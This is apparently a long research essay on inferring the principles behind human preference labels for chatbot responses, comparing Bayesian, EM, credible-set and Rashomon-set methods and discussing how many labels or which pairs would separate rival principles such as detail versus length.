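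*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to write plain-language dimensions of preference, then fits weights on them to each person's choices. In experiments with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, participants could correct the model's inferences after each choice. These corrections set the centre of a bell-curve prior on the weights. The method returns only the most probable weights, but a prior from the participants themselves is easier to defend than one from a language model. For chatbot responses, the method's 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between embeddings. Much of the rest may be irrelevant to preferences, but a posterior over those dimensions couldn't show whether it is.

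Other researchers sample complete explanations in ordinary language. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) keeps a small pool of rules, weights each by how well it fits the data, and uses a language model to revise those that fit poorly. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, use a similar pool of ten hypotheses. In one test, the hidden rule was that four numbers had an even sum. Weighting the hypotheses by fit gave 100% accuracy, whereas an unweighted vote among five separate runs averaged 67.2%, because runs with wrong rules outvoted those with the right one.

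This method would need a change before being used on preference labels. It scores each hypothesis assuming the correct one predicts 95% of the labels. In the 100 comparisons, D matches four more labels than W, so the odds in favour of D over W would be $(0.95/0.05)^4$, or about 130,000 to one. With a rate of 70%, they would be about 30 to one. The method also leaves the prior out of its acceptance rule, because the probability that a language model would write a given hypothesis is hard to calculate.

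Asking a language model how probable each explanation is would be easier than calculating it, but small models do this badly. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, tested versions of a 9-billion-parameter model that recommended flights given a user's earlier choices. Without special training, the model agreed with the correct Bayesian recommendation about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. Training on the Bayesian recommendations raised this to 84%, and training on the users' true choices raised it to 69%. The strongest current models would probably do much better, but an explicit calculation still lets a reader change the prior and see the effect.

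### Latent principles and expectation maximisation

Another approach treats the principle behind each label as a latent (hidden) variable. Expectation maximisation (EM) alternates between using the current model to estimate which principle lies behind each label (the E-step) and refitting the model to those estimates (the M-step).

*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) applies this to chatbot training. In the E-step, a language model writes a first response to a prompt, is given the response that raters preferred, and proposes principles that would improve its own. It then revises its first response according to each principle, without access to the preferred response. The algorithm keeps the principle whose revision shares the most wording with the preferred response, and drops the example if no revision is closer to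 the preferred response than the first response was. In the M-step, the model trains on the successful revisions and the principles behind them.

After four rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 26.9% to 33.4%. A version that also clustered the principles into a short constitution reached 34.9%. By then, the constitutions had shrunk to about half their original size or less.

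That shrinkage could happen even if the method wasn't getting closer to the raters' reasons, because each round trains the model to produce the principles it has just chosen. The method also never uses the rejected response, so it can choose a principle that brings a revision closer to the preferred response even if the rejected one followed that principle equally well. Such a principle can't explain the rater's choice. These are not serious faults for Ramji and colleagues' purpose, which was to improve the model's responses.

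EM also tends to hide uncertainty because it is designed to find the best-fitting values. Suppose each label in the 100 comparisons comes from one principle, either D or W, and we use EM to estimate the share that comes from D. The conflict labels match D 70% of the time, exactly as they would if every label came from D, so EM estimates the share at 100%. A posterior calculation on the same labels gave a 32% chance that length plays a part.

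### Inclusion probabilities and synonyms

The most common summary of a posterior over sets is the inclusion probability of each principle, the sum of the probabilities of all the sets that contain it. With equal priors on our three explanations, D has an inclusion probability of 98% and W has 32%. Nearly all of W's 32% comes from the explanation in which raters use both principles. Readers who see only the inclusion probabilities may think W is an alternative to D, so a report should also give the probabilities of the leading sets.

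Synonyms can also make inclusion probabilities misleading. Suppose the discoverer phrases D in ten ways that always produce the same votes, and the analyst allows only one principle in the explanation and divides D's prior equally among the ten wordings. Each wording then has an inclusion probability of 9.7%, a tenth of D's 97%. A report that listed only principles above 50% would be empty, even though the raters almost certainly prefer detail.

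BC-LLM's results contain examples of this. In the planted test, the sampled lists contained many versions of the smoking question. Feng and colleagues consider this the right behaviour because the data can't distinguish the versions. In the hospital example, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the lists and "substance dependence" in 6%. The probability that at least one belongs is between 76% and 82%, depending on how often they appeared together.

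### Credible sets from genetics

Geneticists have the same problem when people inherit neighbouring genetic variants together. They may be able to tell that one of the variants affects a disease, but not which one. A method called SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects", treats the list of weights on the variants as a sum of a few separate effects, each due to one variant. For each effect, it reports a credible set, the smallest group of variants with, say, a 95% probability of containing the one responsible.

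For principles, the ten wordings of D would form one credible set, which would make their total probability of 97% easy to see. Without the ten conflict pairs, D and W would each have a probability of 50% and would share a set. With those pairs, D has a probability of 97%, so the 95% credible set contains only D, and a 99% set contains both D and W.

These figures are based on the assumption that a single principle produces the effect, so they again leave out the possibility that both matter equally. SuSiE can include a second effect, but a set with several members still doesn't show that only one of them matters to the raters. Users of SuSiE also usually discard sets whose members are only weakly correlated, since those tend to reflect a lack of information. Doing so here would remove the honesty principle from the report, so the report needs a separate list of principles that the data couldn't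 test. The original method is for continuous measurements, so preference labels need a logistic version.

### The range of a principle's importance

A report can also describe how much a principle's importance varies across the Rashomon set, which requires no priors on the explanations. For the 100 comparisons, this set could contain every pair of weights for D and W that gives the labels at least 15% of their probability under the best-fitting weights. If we hold the sum of the two weights at its best-fitting value of 0.85, D's weight can range from 0.2 to 1.6 and W's from −0.8 to 0.6. Raters therefore favour detail in every explanation in this range, but they may like, dislike or ignore length. H's weight has no limits in either direction.

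The 15% margin is a choice, and a stricter one would give narrower ranges. Ranges also don't show which values within them are more plausible. But with ranges, a prior can't mask a lack of information, so they are useful to report alongside inclusion probabilities.

Rudin and colleagues list variable importance for four kinds of credit model, which gives an idea of what such a report looks like. Scrambling an outside estimate of the applicant's risk raised error by 1% to 18%, depending on the model, and scrambling the number of recent credit inquiries raised it by 1% to 8%. The full ranges are at least this wide, because other good models could fall outside them. For some simple kinds of model, programs can find every good one. TreeFARMS, for example, does this for small decision trees, and found 1,365 good trees for a well-known dataset on reoffending. An analyst who uses a decision tree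 as the executor could run TreeFARMS on the principles' votes and report how many of the good trees use each principle.

### Necessary and possible preferences

Readers sometimes care more about what the raters would choose than about why. Robust ordinal regression, a method from decision analysis, infers preferences from every scoring rule compatible with a person's past choices. A preference for A over B is necessary if all of those rules support it, and possible if at least one does.

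In our example, raters necessarily prefer a response that is both longer and more detailed, because all three explanations favour it. If one response is longer and the other is more detailed, either preference is possible. The same is true if only one response is honest, once we allow explanations that include H.

The original method keeps only scoring rules that reproduce every choice. In the 100 comparisons, it would reject every rule that favours detail or length, because 27 labels go against both. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, object that a person's mistakes can cause such methods to rule out their true preferences. They instead use a Bradley–Terry likelihood, which makes a rule less probable when it conflicts with some answers but doesn't exclude it. An analyst could then call a preference necessary if rules with a total posterior probability of 95% support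 it.

The posterior also gives a probability for each choice. With equal priors, raters will choose the more detailed response over a longer one with probability

$$0.68\times0.7+0.02\times0.3+0.30\times0.5\approx0.63.$$

Leaving out "both" raises this to 0.69, a small change compared with the drop from 32% to 3% in the probability that length plays a part. A report can therefore be fairly reliable about what raters choose without being reliable about why.

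### Including disagreement between annotator models

All these figures assume that the annotator model's votes are correct, but even random errors in the votes would change them. Clifford and colleagues found that two runs of the same annotator model differed on 19.5% of votes, which is what we would expect if about 11% of its votes were random errors. At that error rate, a principle that truly matches 70% of the labels would appear to match about 66%.

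Differences in interpretation can be worse. The second annotator model from the earlier example picks the longer response as more detailed in five of the seven conflict pairs where D had matched the label. With its votes, D and W conflict on only five pairs, and the label matches D on two of them and W on three. There are two natural ways to combine its results with the first model's.

| Votes | D alone | W alone | Both equally |
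|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator model | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Second annotator model | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Plain average | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Average weighted by fit | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The weighted average treats the choice of annotator model as another unknown and applies Bayes' rule to it. In the second model's votes, D and W agree with each other but contradict the label on five more pairs than in the first model's, so the labels are about 18 times as likely under the first model's votes.

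This weighting makes sense if the models interpret "detailed" differently and we want the interpretation closest to the raters'. But an annotator model whose votes on single principles follow its overall preference will also fit the labels well, and so would get a high weight. I would therefore report each annotator model's results separately and use an average only as a summary. Clifford and colleagues similarly recommend naming the discoverer, annotator model and executor whenever a constitution serves as evidence about a dataset. They also suggest sending people the pairs whose predicted labels change with the model or executor, since they show where a principle needs clearer wording.

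Another option is to discard doubtful votes. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) does this for machine-made descriptions of images, using a method called conformal risk control. The method uses a separate calibration set to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the average loss on new examples of the same kind below a chosen limit. An analyst could apply this to votes by having people check 200 of them and counting the share of the 200 that are wrong but pass the threshold. To hold this share to 10% on new votes, it must be no more than 9.55% on the 200, because the method subtracts a small allowance for sample size. Li and Huai measure loss by the similarity of embeddings, which wouldn't show whether the annotator model understood a principle as people do.

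### Testing the probabilities on planted principles

If a method gives many claims a probability of 70%, about 70% of them should be true. Nobody can check this on ordinary preference labels, because nobody knows the raters' real principles. It is possible with planted ones:

1. Take real response pairs and draw a set of true principles at random from the prior.
2. Create labels that follow those principles, with a realistic amount of noise.
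3. Run the whole method on the labels, including the discoverer, and record the probability it gives to each principle.
4. Repeat many times, group the claims by their stated probability, and count how many in each group are true.

If we simulated 3,000 sets of labels for the same 100 comparisons, 1,000 from each explanation, seven of the ten conflict labels would match D in about 267 sets from "D alone", 9 from "W alone" and 117 from "both equally". "D alone" produces 68% of these 393 sets, which is its posterior probability under equal priors.

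The same test can reveal the error of leaving out the possibility that raters use both principles. If the raters weigh the two principles equally, their labels on cases where the principles conflict are coin tosses, and these labels split seven to three or more unevenly in 34% of datasets. In each of those datasets, an analyst who left out "both" would wrongly be at least 97% sure that the raters use one particular principle alone.

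The experiment with planted clinical notes was only a partial test of this kind. Feng and colleagues measured how much of the posterior fell on true concepts and how well calibrated the model's label predictions were. They didn't check whether concepts assigned a 70% probability were true 70% of the time.

A test with planted principles can also be too easy. If the same language model creates the labels and casts the votes, it will misread principles the same way in both steps and the test will miss those errors, so people or a different model should create the labels. The labels should have realistic noise, since a method that works when they are 98% consistent may fail when they are 70% consistent. A method can be well calibrated without being informative. If half of the planted sets include honesty, a method that always gives honesty a probability of 50% will be perfectly calibrated, but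 it won't distinguish the sets that include honesty from those that don't.

### A specimen report

For the 100 comparisons, a compact report could read as follows.

We considered three explanations for 100 preference labels: raters favour detail, length, or both equally. We assumed that raters choose the favoured response 70% of the time, and set the prior probability that they also favour honesty at 50%. When one response was both longer and more detailed, raters chose it in 63 of 90 pairs. The longer response was less detailed in ten pairs according to the first annotator model's votes, and in five according to the second's. The two responses in a pair never differed in honesty, so the labels provide no evidence about whether raters favour it. We did not consider explanations based on any other principle.

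| Probability that | First annotator model, equal priors | First annotator model, prior of 0.10 for "both" | Second annotator model, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters favour detail | 98% | 97% | 59% |
| Raters favour length | 32% | 12% | 82% |
| Raters favour honesty | 50% (prior only) | 50% (prior only) | 50% (prior only) |
| Raters choose the more detailed response over a longer one | 63% | 67% | 45% |

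## When does the choice between rival principle sets matter, and what data would settle it?

The specimen report leaves two questions about the 100 comparisons unanswered. The first is whether raters who follow "select the more detailed response" (D) also follow "select the longer response" (W). The second is whether they care about "select the more honest response" (H). How much either question matters depends on what someone wants to do with the constitution.

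Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. Let $f(c)$ be the labels that raters following constitution $c$ would give on unlimited pairs of the available kind, and let $g(c)$ be whatever we want to compute from $c$, such as a prediction or a trained model. The use tolerates the ambiguity if

$$f(c_1)=f(c_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(c_1)=g(c_2)$$

for all constitutions $c_1$ and $c_2$. In other words, explanations that the labels can't separate must all lead to the same result. With a finite dataset, an analyst can ask how much $g$ varies across the Rashomon set.

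The same ambiguity can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores for every response to a prompt doesn't change any label or which response the model ranks first. But some developers combine several reward models by taking each response's lowest score, and then the constant can change which response wins. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 1 and 2. If we add 10 to both of the first model's scores, B wins. If we add 10 to both of the second model's scores instead, A wins. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this problem with a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

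### Predicting similar labels

On new pairs like the 100, adding H to D changes no predictions, and if the rates stay the same, choosing W instead of D lowers accuracy by only four points.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about inferring an agent's aims from its behaviour. Knowing the agent's true aims is necessary for understanding it but not for imitating it.

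Findeis and colleagues tested this use on HH-RLHF. They inferred one constitution from 100 helpfulness labels and another from 100 harmlessness labels, then had GPT-4o-mini use each to label 1,000 new pairs of the same kind. The model reproduced the human labels better with each constitution than with none. Quite different constitutions might have done equally well, but that is not an objection to this use.

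The new pairs have to be similar to the old ones. If a new chatbot pads its answers, so that D and W conflict on half the pairs, D will still predict 70% of the labels but W only 50%, although the raters haven't changed. Before anyone labels the new data, an analyst can count how often the rival constitutions disagree on it, which gives an upper limit on how much the choice between them can matter.

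### Auditing a dataset for biases

An auditor wants to know whether any explanation that fits the labels well contains a harmful principle. The auditor doesn't need to choose one explanation, because the question covers the whole Rashomon set. Findeis and colleagues argue that a harmful principle that fits the labels is a warning even if no rater used it. Movva and colleagues make the same point about their features, which a model can learn even if they didn't cause the raters' choices.

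Findeis and colleagues ran such an audit with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI). They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out possible biases by hand, and had GPT-4o-mini vote on them across about 13,000 pairs. The table gives the share of labels that match each principle on the pairs where it applies, and the approximate number of such pairs.

| "Select the response that..." | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
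|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52.2% of 520 | 57.1% of 4,970 | 57.7% of 7,260 |
| contains redundant information | 44.7% of 47 | 39.7% of 650 | 35.1% of 220 |
| provides a numbered list format | 73.4% of 79 | 62.3% of 2,330 | 71.6% of 1,330 |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 58.6% of 70 | 57.1% of 580 | 49.1% of 2,340 |
| promotes divisive political statements | 50.0% of 6 | 52.2% of 92 | 39.2% of 490 |

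The preference for long answers in Chatbot Arena and PRISM is far too large to be chance. But raters in both datasets tended to avoid redundant information, so they may have liked the extra content rather than the length. Either way, a reward model could learn to reward length itself.

Ambiguity about which principle explains the labels matters more when correcting the data than when warning of a possible bias. Deleting pairs in which a longer response won would reduce a bias towards padding, but it would also discard evidence that people like thorough answers. Findeis and colleagues similarly point out that raters who chose unhedged answers may have been reacting against models that hedge too much.

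Sometimes it is clear how to correct preference labels even if we don't know why people voted as they did. Movva and colleagues relabelled the examples in which Chatbot Arena users had preferred harmful answers to refusals, and safety on the benchmark RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss of overall performance.

An audit that finds no harmful principle proves much less than one that does. The Chatbot Arena figure for divisive political statements comes from 92 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 62%, so those raters could clearly like such statements or clearly dislike them. If a harmful principle applies to only 1% of pairs and raters follow it in 70% of those, an auditor would need about 47 relevant pairs, and therefore about 4,700 labels, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. The discovery method also has to propose the principle before anyone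 can test it. Findeis and colleagues accept that ICAI is very unlikely to find every harmful bias, though it is more likely to find the more prominent ones.

### Explaining what a group values

When the aim is to explain a group's values, $g(c)$ is the explanation itself, so almost no error in it is tolerable. Reporting that a country's raters value length, when they value detail, misdescribes them even if the two principles predict nearly the same labels and reconstruction accuracy is high.

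The ICAI software displays a warning with every constitution it generates, because Findeis and colleagues think the method can describe only a set of labels, not the raters' reasoning. A careful description of a group would include only what all the good explanations share, such as the preference in the 100 comparisons for responses that are both longer and more detailed.

### Training a model that will meet new situations

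A trained model may encounter situations that the raters never judged. Skalse and colleagues proved how badly an inferred reward can transfer when an agent's actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 101 and −99, so data that reveal only the average can't distinguish them. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 60%, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 21.

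Their theorem shows that if an action's outcome probabilities change, the inferred reward can imply any value for that action. This holds for data that depend only on averages over outcomes, including an agent's observed behaviour. The unlimited noisy comparisons described earlier would avoid the problem, except for events that were impossible before and have become possible. A choice between an honest and a dishonest response is one such event, because it was not possible in the 100 comparisons.

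The clearest experiment with reward models is still the one in *Helping or Herding?* Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for chatbot helpfulness averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out labels, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

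Despite this near-equal accuracy, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different favourites more than half the time when given 16 responses to the same prompt. Models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's favourite significantly lower than that model did, and lower than models from the same run did, which suggests that the models weren't just choosing between about equally good responses. When the researchers trained a language model against one reward model, the reward models agreed less about its outputs.

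The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. The labels had left some choices open, and random variation in pretraining settled them. In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, documents chosen by the researchers settled such choices.

More recent results are similar. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models trained with five different seeds varied by only about 0.011 in their overall RewardBench 2 score, but by 0.072 in the category for near-ties. With the seed fixed, the variation in that category fell to 0.008. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data scored identical responses with an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. Constant offsets between models could not explain all of this variance. In the Bradley–Terry model, an error of 2 in the score difference between two responses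 changes a preference probability of 50% to 88%.

How a model computes its reward also matters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model built from the same language models, data and training objective. An explicit reward model adds a scoring layer to the language model. An implicit one, such as direct preference optimization produces, derives the score from how probable the language model finds the response. On paraphrased or translated responses, the implicit models usually predicted the labels less well, because they relied more on particular words. But they did as well or better on mathematics and code. This is weaker evidence about explanations that fit the labels equally well, since the implicit models were often less accurate on the original kind of data too.

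Two reward models that rank every response identically can still produce different chatbots. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), researchers shrank the gaps between the scores of a reward that was correct by definition, without changing their order. The altered reward worked less well for training than some less accurate rewards, because the small gaps gave the chatbot little to learn from.

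Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging several reward models works better than using one, especially when the models come from different pretraining runs. But the models shared some errors. For example, chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts, and every reward model gave those layouts high scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of both findings. If the models' errors average out to zero, the ensemble's result approaches the best achievable one as the number of models $n$ grows, with a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt n$. Shared errors remain however many models are added. Averaging constitutions would have the same limit if the discoverer never proposed H.

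Ordinary tests can miss differences between models trained on different constitutions. *Beyond Preferences* compared a constitution from ICAI with one from its own method, which also uses people's written reasons and values. Copies of Mistral-7B trained on the two constitutions scored 62.1% and 62.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of the ICAI model's responses and 11% of the other model's. All ten of ICAI's principles concerned matters such as clarity, structure and detail, and a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be worse than a vague one. The constitutions didn't come from identical data, so the experiment doesn't compare equally good explanations of the same labels. But it shows what can happen when a constitution leaves out a principle that the labels hardly tested.

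### How many labels would separate D from W?

Suppose raters follow D and choose the response it favours 70% of the time. Only labels on pairs where D and W conflict change the odds of D over W. Each such label multiplies those odds by $0.7/0.3\approx2.33$ if it matches D and divides them by the same number if it matches W.

To reach odds of 100 to 1, D needs a lead of $\ln 100/\ln 2.33\approx5.4$ labels. Each conflicting pair adds $0.7-0.3=0.4$ to its lead on average, so this takes about

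$$\frac{5.4}{0.4}\approx14$$

conflicting pairs. If only a tenth of randomly chosen pairs conflict, it takes about 136 labels. These are averages, and after 14 conflicting pairs the odds reach 100 to 1 only 58% of the time. An analyst who wants a 95% chance of getting there should plan for nearly 40.

(The other pairs aren't worthless. If nobody knows how reliable the raters are, pairs on which D and W agree help to estimate the 70%, which determines how much each conflicting label counts.)

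Ruling out the possibility that raters give D and W equal weight takes longer. On conflicting pairs, that explanation predicts an even split instead of 70 to 30. The average gain in log-odds per pair is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}\approx0.082,$$

compared with 0.34 when W alone is the rival. Odds of 100 to 1 now require about 56 conflicting pairs, or 560 random ones. Deciding that raters prefer detail to length is therefore much easier than showing that length plays no part.

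### Choosing pairs, editing them and changing the situation

Pairs on which rival principle sets disagree are much more informative, so it makes sense to look for them before collecting labels. An annotator model can apply each remaining principle set to a large pool of unlabelled pairs, and raters can then judge the pairs where the results differ. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls the equivalent practice for reward models active reward modeling.

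A common criterion is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty from a label. The posterior from the previous section puts 0.68 on D alone, 0.02 on W alone and 0.30 on both equally. Under that posterior, a label on a pair where D and W conflict has an expected gain of 0.032 bits, and a label on a pair where they agree has none. If H starts with a probability of 50%, a label on a pair that differs only in honesty has an expected gain of 0.030 bits about H. These gains are small because raters are noisy, but we would learn more about honesty from a few dozen such labels than from 10,000 of the original kind.

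Pairs chosen this way are unrepresentative, so raters' average behaviour on them doesn't generalise to the whole dataset unless the analyst corrects for the selection. Searching for conflicts between D and W also won't find the cases that matter for a principle nobody has thought of, so the sample should still include some random pairs.

If natural pairs never differ in honesty, someone has to make pairs that do. An editor could change one true statement in a response to a false one and leave the rest unchanged. If raters then favour the honest version 70% of the time, about 56 labels will, on average, give odds of 100 to 1 that they prefer it.

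Length is harder to edit on its own. Adding words without adding detail usually means repetition, and the audit found that raters tend to avoid redundant information. A test with padded answers could therefore suggest that raters dislike length when they only dislike repetition. Honesty poses a similar problem, because raters who don't notice a false statement will seem not to care about it.

Another approach is to vary the situation. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can choose an agent's environments can recover its reward as fully as is theoretically possible, with relatively few experiments. Skalse and colleagues also recommend combining data from several environments. For preference labels, this could mean adding new topics or offering more responses to choose from. In the earlier example of two raters who differ only on high-stakes questions outside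 medicine, telling them apart requires a few conversations about guilty pleas. Sen's cake example requires a third option to distinguish the rival principles.

### Can raters just say why?

In an example from *Beyond Preferences*, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses ask for clarification, and the rater prefers the longer, more detailed one. D and W both fit this preference. But the rater wrote that the other response was "a little snarky" and that its request to rephrase "in English" seemed dismissive, which can't be inferred from the label alone.

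The paper's method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), uses such reasons in four steps.

1. A language model rewrites each reason as one or more general principles.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles.
3. A language model summarises the most central principles in each group.
4. The algorithm scores the summaries by how well they predict the labels and keeps the best five.

Another five principles come from PRISM participants' descriptions of how AI should behave in general. The method groups these descriptions too, and keeps the groups with the most internal agreement.

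In a survey, 51 people compared GCAI's constitution with one from ICAI. For their own use, 41 preferred GCAI's and 10 preferred ICAI's. On moral grounding, 43 favoured GCAI's and 2 favoured ICAI's, with six ties. But when 50 other people judged the principles one at a time, the two sets were almost equal, and the clearest difference, on fairness, favoured ICAI's. The paper attributes this to people judging a constitution as a whole.

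This is good evidence that people like GCAI's constitution, but poor evidence that reasons help to recover the raters' principles. Half of GCAI's principles came from general statements of values, which ICAI didn't receive. All 70 survey answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, themes more common in those general statements, favoured GCAI's constitution. The participants also weren't the original raters, and nobody asked them which constitution described those raters better. A fairer test would give ICAI and a reasons-only version of GCAI the same labels, then check which constitution better predicts the same raters' choices on new pairs on which the two constitutions disagree.

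Reasons for particular choices also can't fill every gap in the labels, because a rater won't cite honesty when both responses are equally honest. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, which supplied GCAI's reasons, safety-related words appeared in 2.5% of the explanations and fairness-related words in 0.7%. In PRISM's general statements, the figures were 10.7% and 11.5%. Asking people what they want from AI in general is therefore a better way to learn about H, although they may not act on what they say.

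### How far to trust the reasons

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare pairs of mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. One group only chose a mushroom, a second also compared the features one by one, and a third did both and described which features mattered. The reward model learned fastest from the third group, especially when only one feature counted. This group did not take significantly longer than the first, though with 12 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate difference.

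The method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms and assumes the label would stay the same. But Peng and colleagues had told the participants which features made a mushroom tasty. The study therefore shows that people can report reasons they have been given, but not whether they know the reasons for their own preferences.

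Psychologists have long doubted that they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Under the rule for mushrooms, position would count as irrelevant.

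Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the useful question is when people can report their reasons accurately, not whether they ever can. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that reports are more reliable when people describe what they are thinking at the time than when they have to explain a choice afterwards. Comparing two chatbot answers takes some conscious thought, so raters may know more about their reasons than the shoppers did. Raters could also say what they notice while reading instead of justifying the choice later.

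Movva and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson as a reason to expect few matches between raters' explanations and the features their method found. The explanations nevertheless matched a pair's active features nearly twice as often as random inactive ones. This is encouraging, but an active feature is by definition a way in which the two responses differ. A rater who simply describes a visible difference will therefore match an active feature more often than an inactive one, even if that difference had no effect on the choice. A better test would compare how often explanations match active features that predict the label with how often they match active features that don't.

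Stated reasons help distinguish rival explanations only to the extent that the explanations predict different reasons. Suppose raters who follow D cite detail 80% of the time, and raters who follow W cite it 50% of the time because it sounds more respectable than length. About 24 independent reasons would then give odds of 100 to 1 for D, compared with 136 random labels. If W's followers also cited detail 80% of the time, the reasons would not help distinguish D from W. Labels on conflicting pairs can show whether raters who say they want detail still choose the more detailed response when it is shorter. Stated reasons are probably most useful for suggesting principles that a discoverer would miss, which can then be tested against raters' choices.

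### What more comparisons cannot settle

Some ambiguities would remain after any number of well-chosen comparisons. For example, comparisons never show whether both responses to a prompt are good or both are bad. Ratings of single responses can, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such ratings don't have the problem of arbitrary constants. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity whenever each can rule out something the other can't, but they add that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities unresolved.

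Comparisons also don't show how much a choice matters to one person relative to another. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the labels would have been the same whether poorer students gained 1 unit or 10 from hearing about the grant. A developer could ask the students what happened when they didn't hear about it, but would still need a moral view about how to weigh their losses against other users' mild annoyance.

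Comparisons also cannot separate values from mistakes without an assumption about how people choose. Suppose raters prefer confident answers, but lose that preference once they have checked the facts. Most people would conclude that the raters wanted true answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image explanation, in which raters want the opposite and always choose badly, fits the choices before and after the check equally well. Testing whether preferences change after a fact check is still worthwhile, because it requires assuming that people choose better when they know more, which is much easier to accept than assuming that they never make systematic mistakes.
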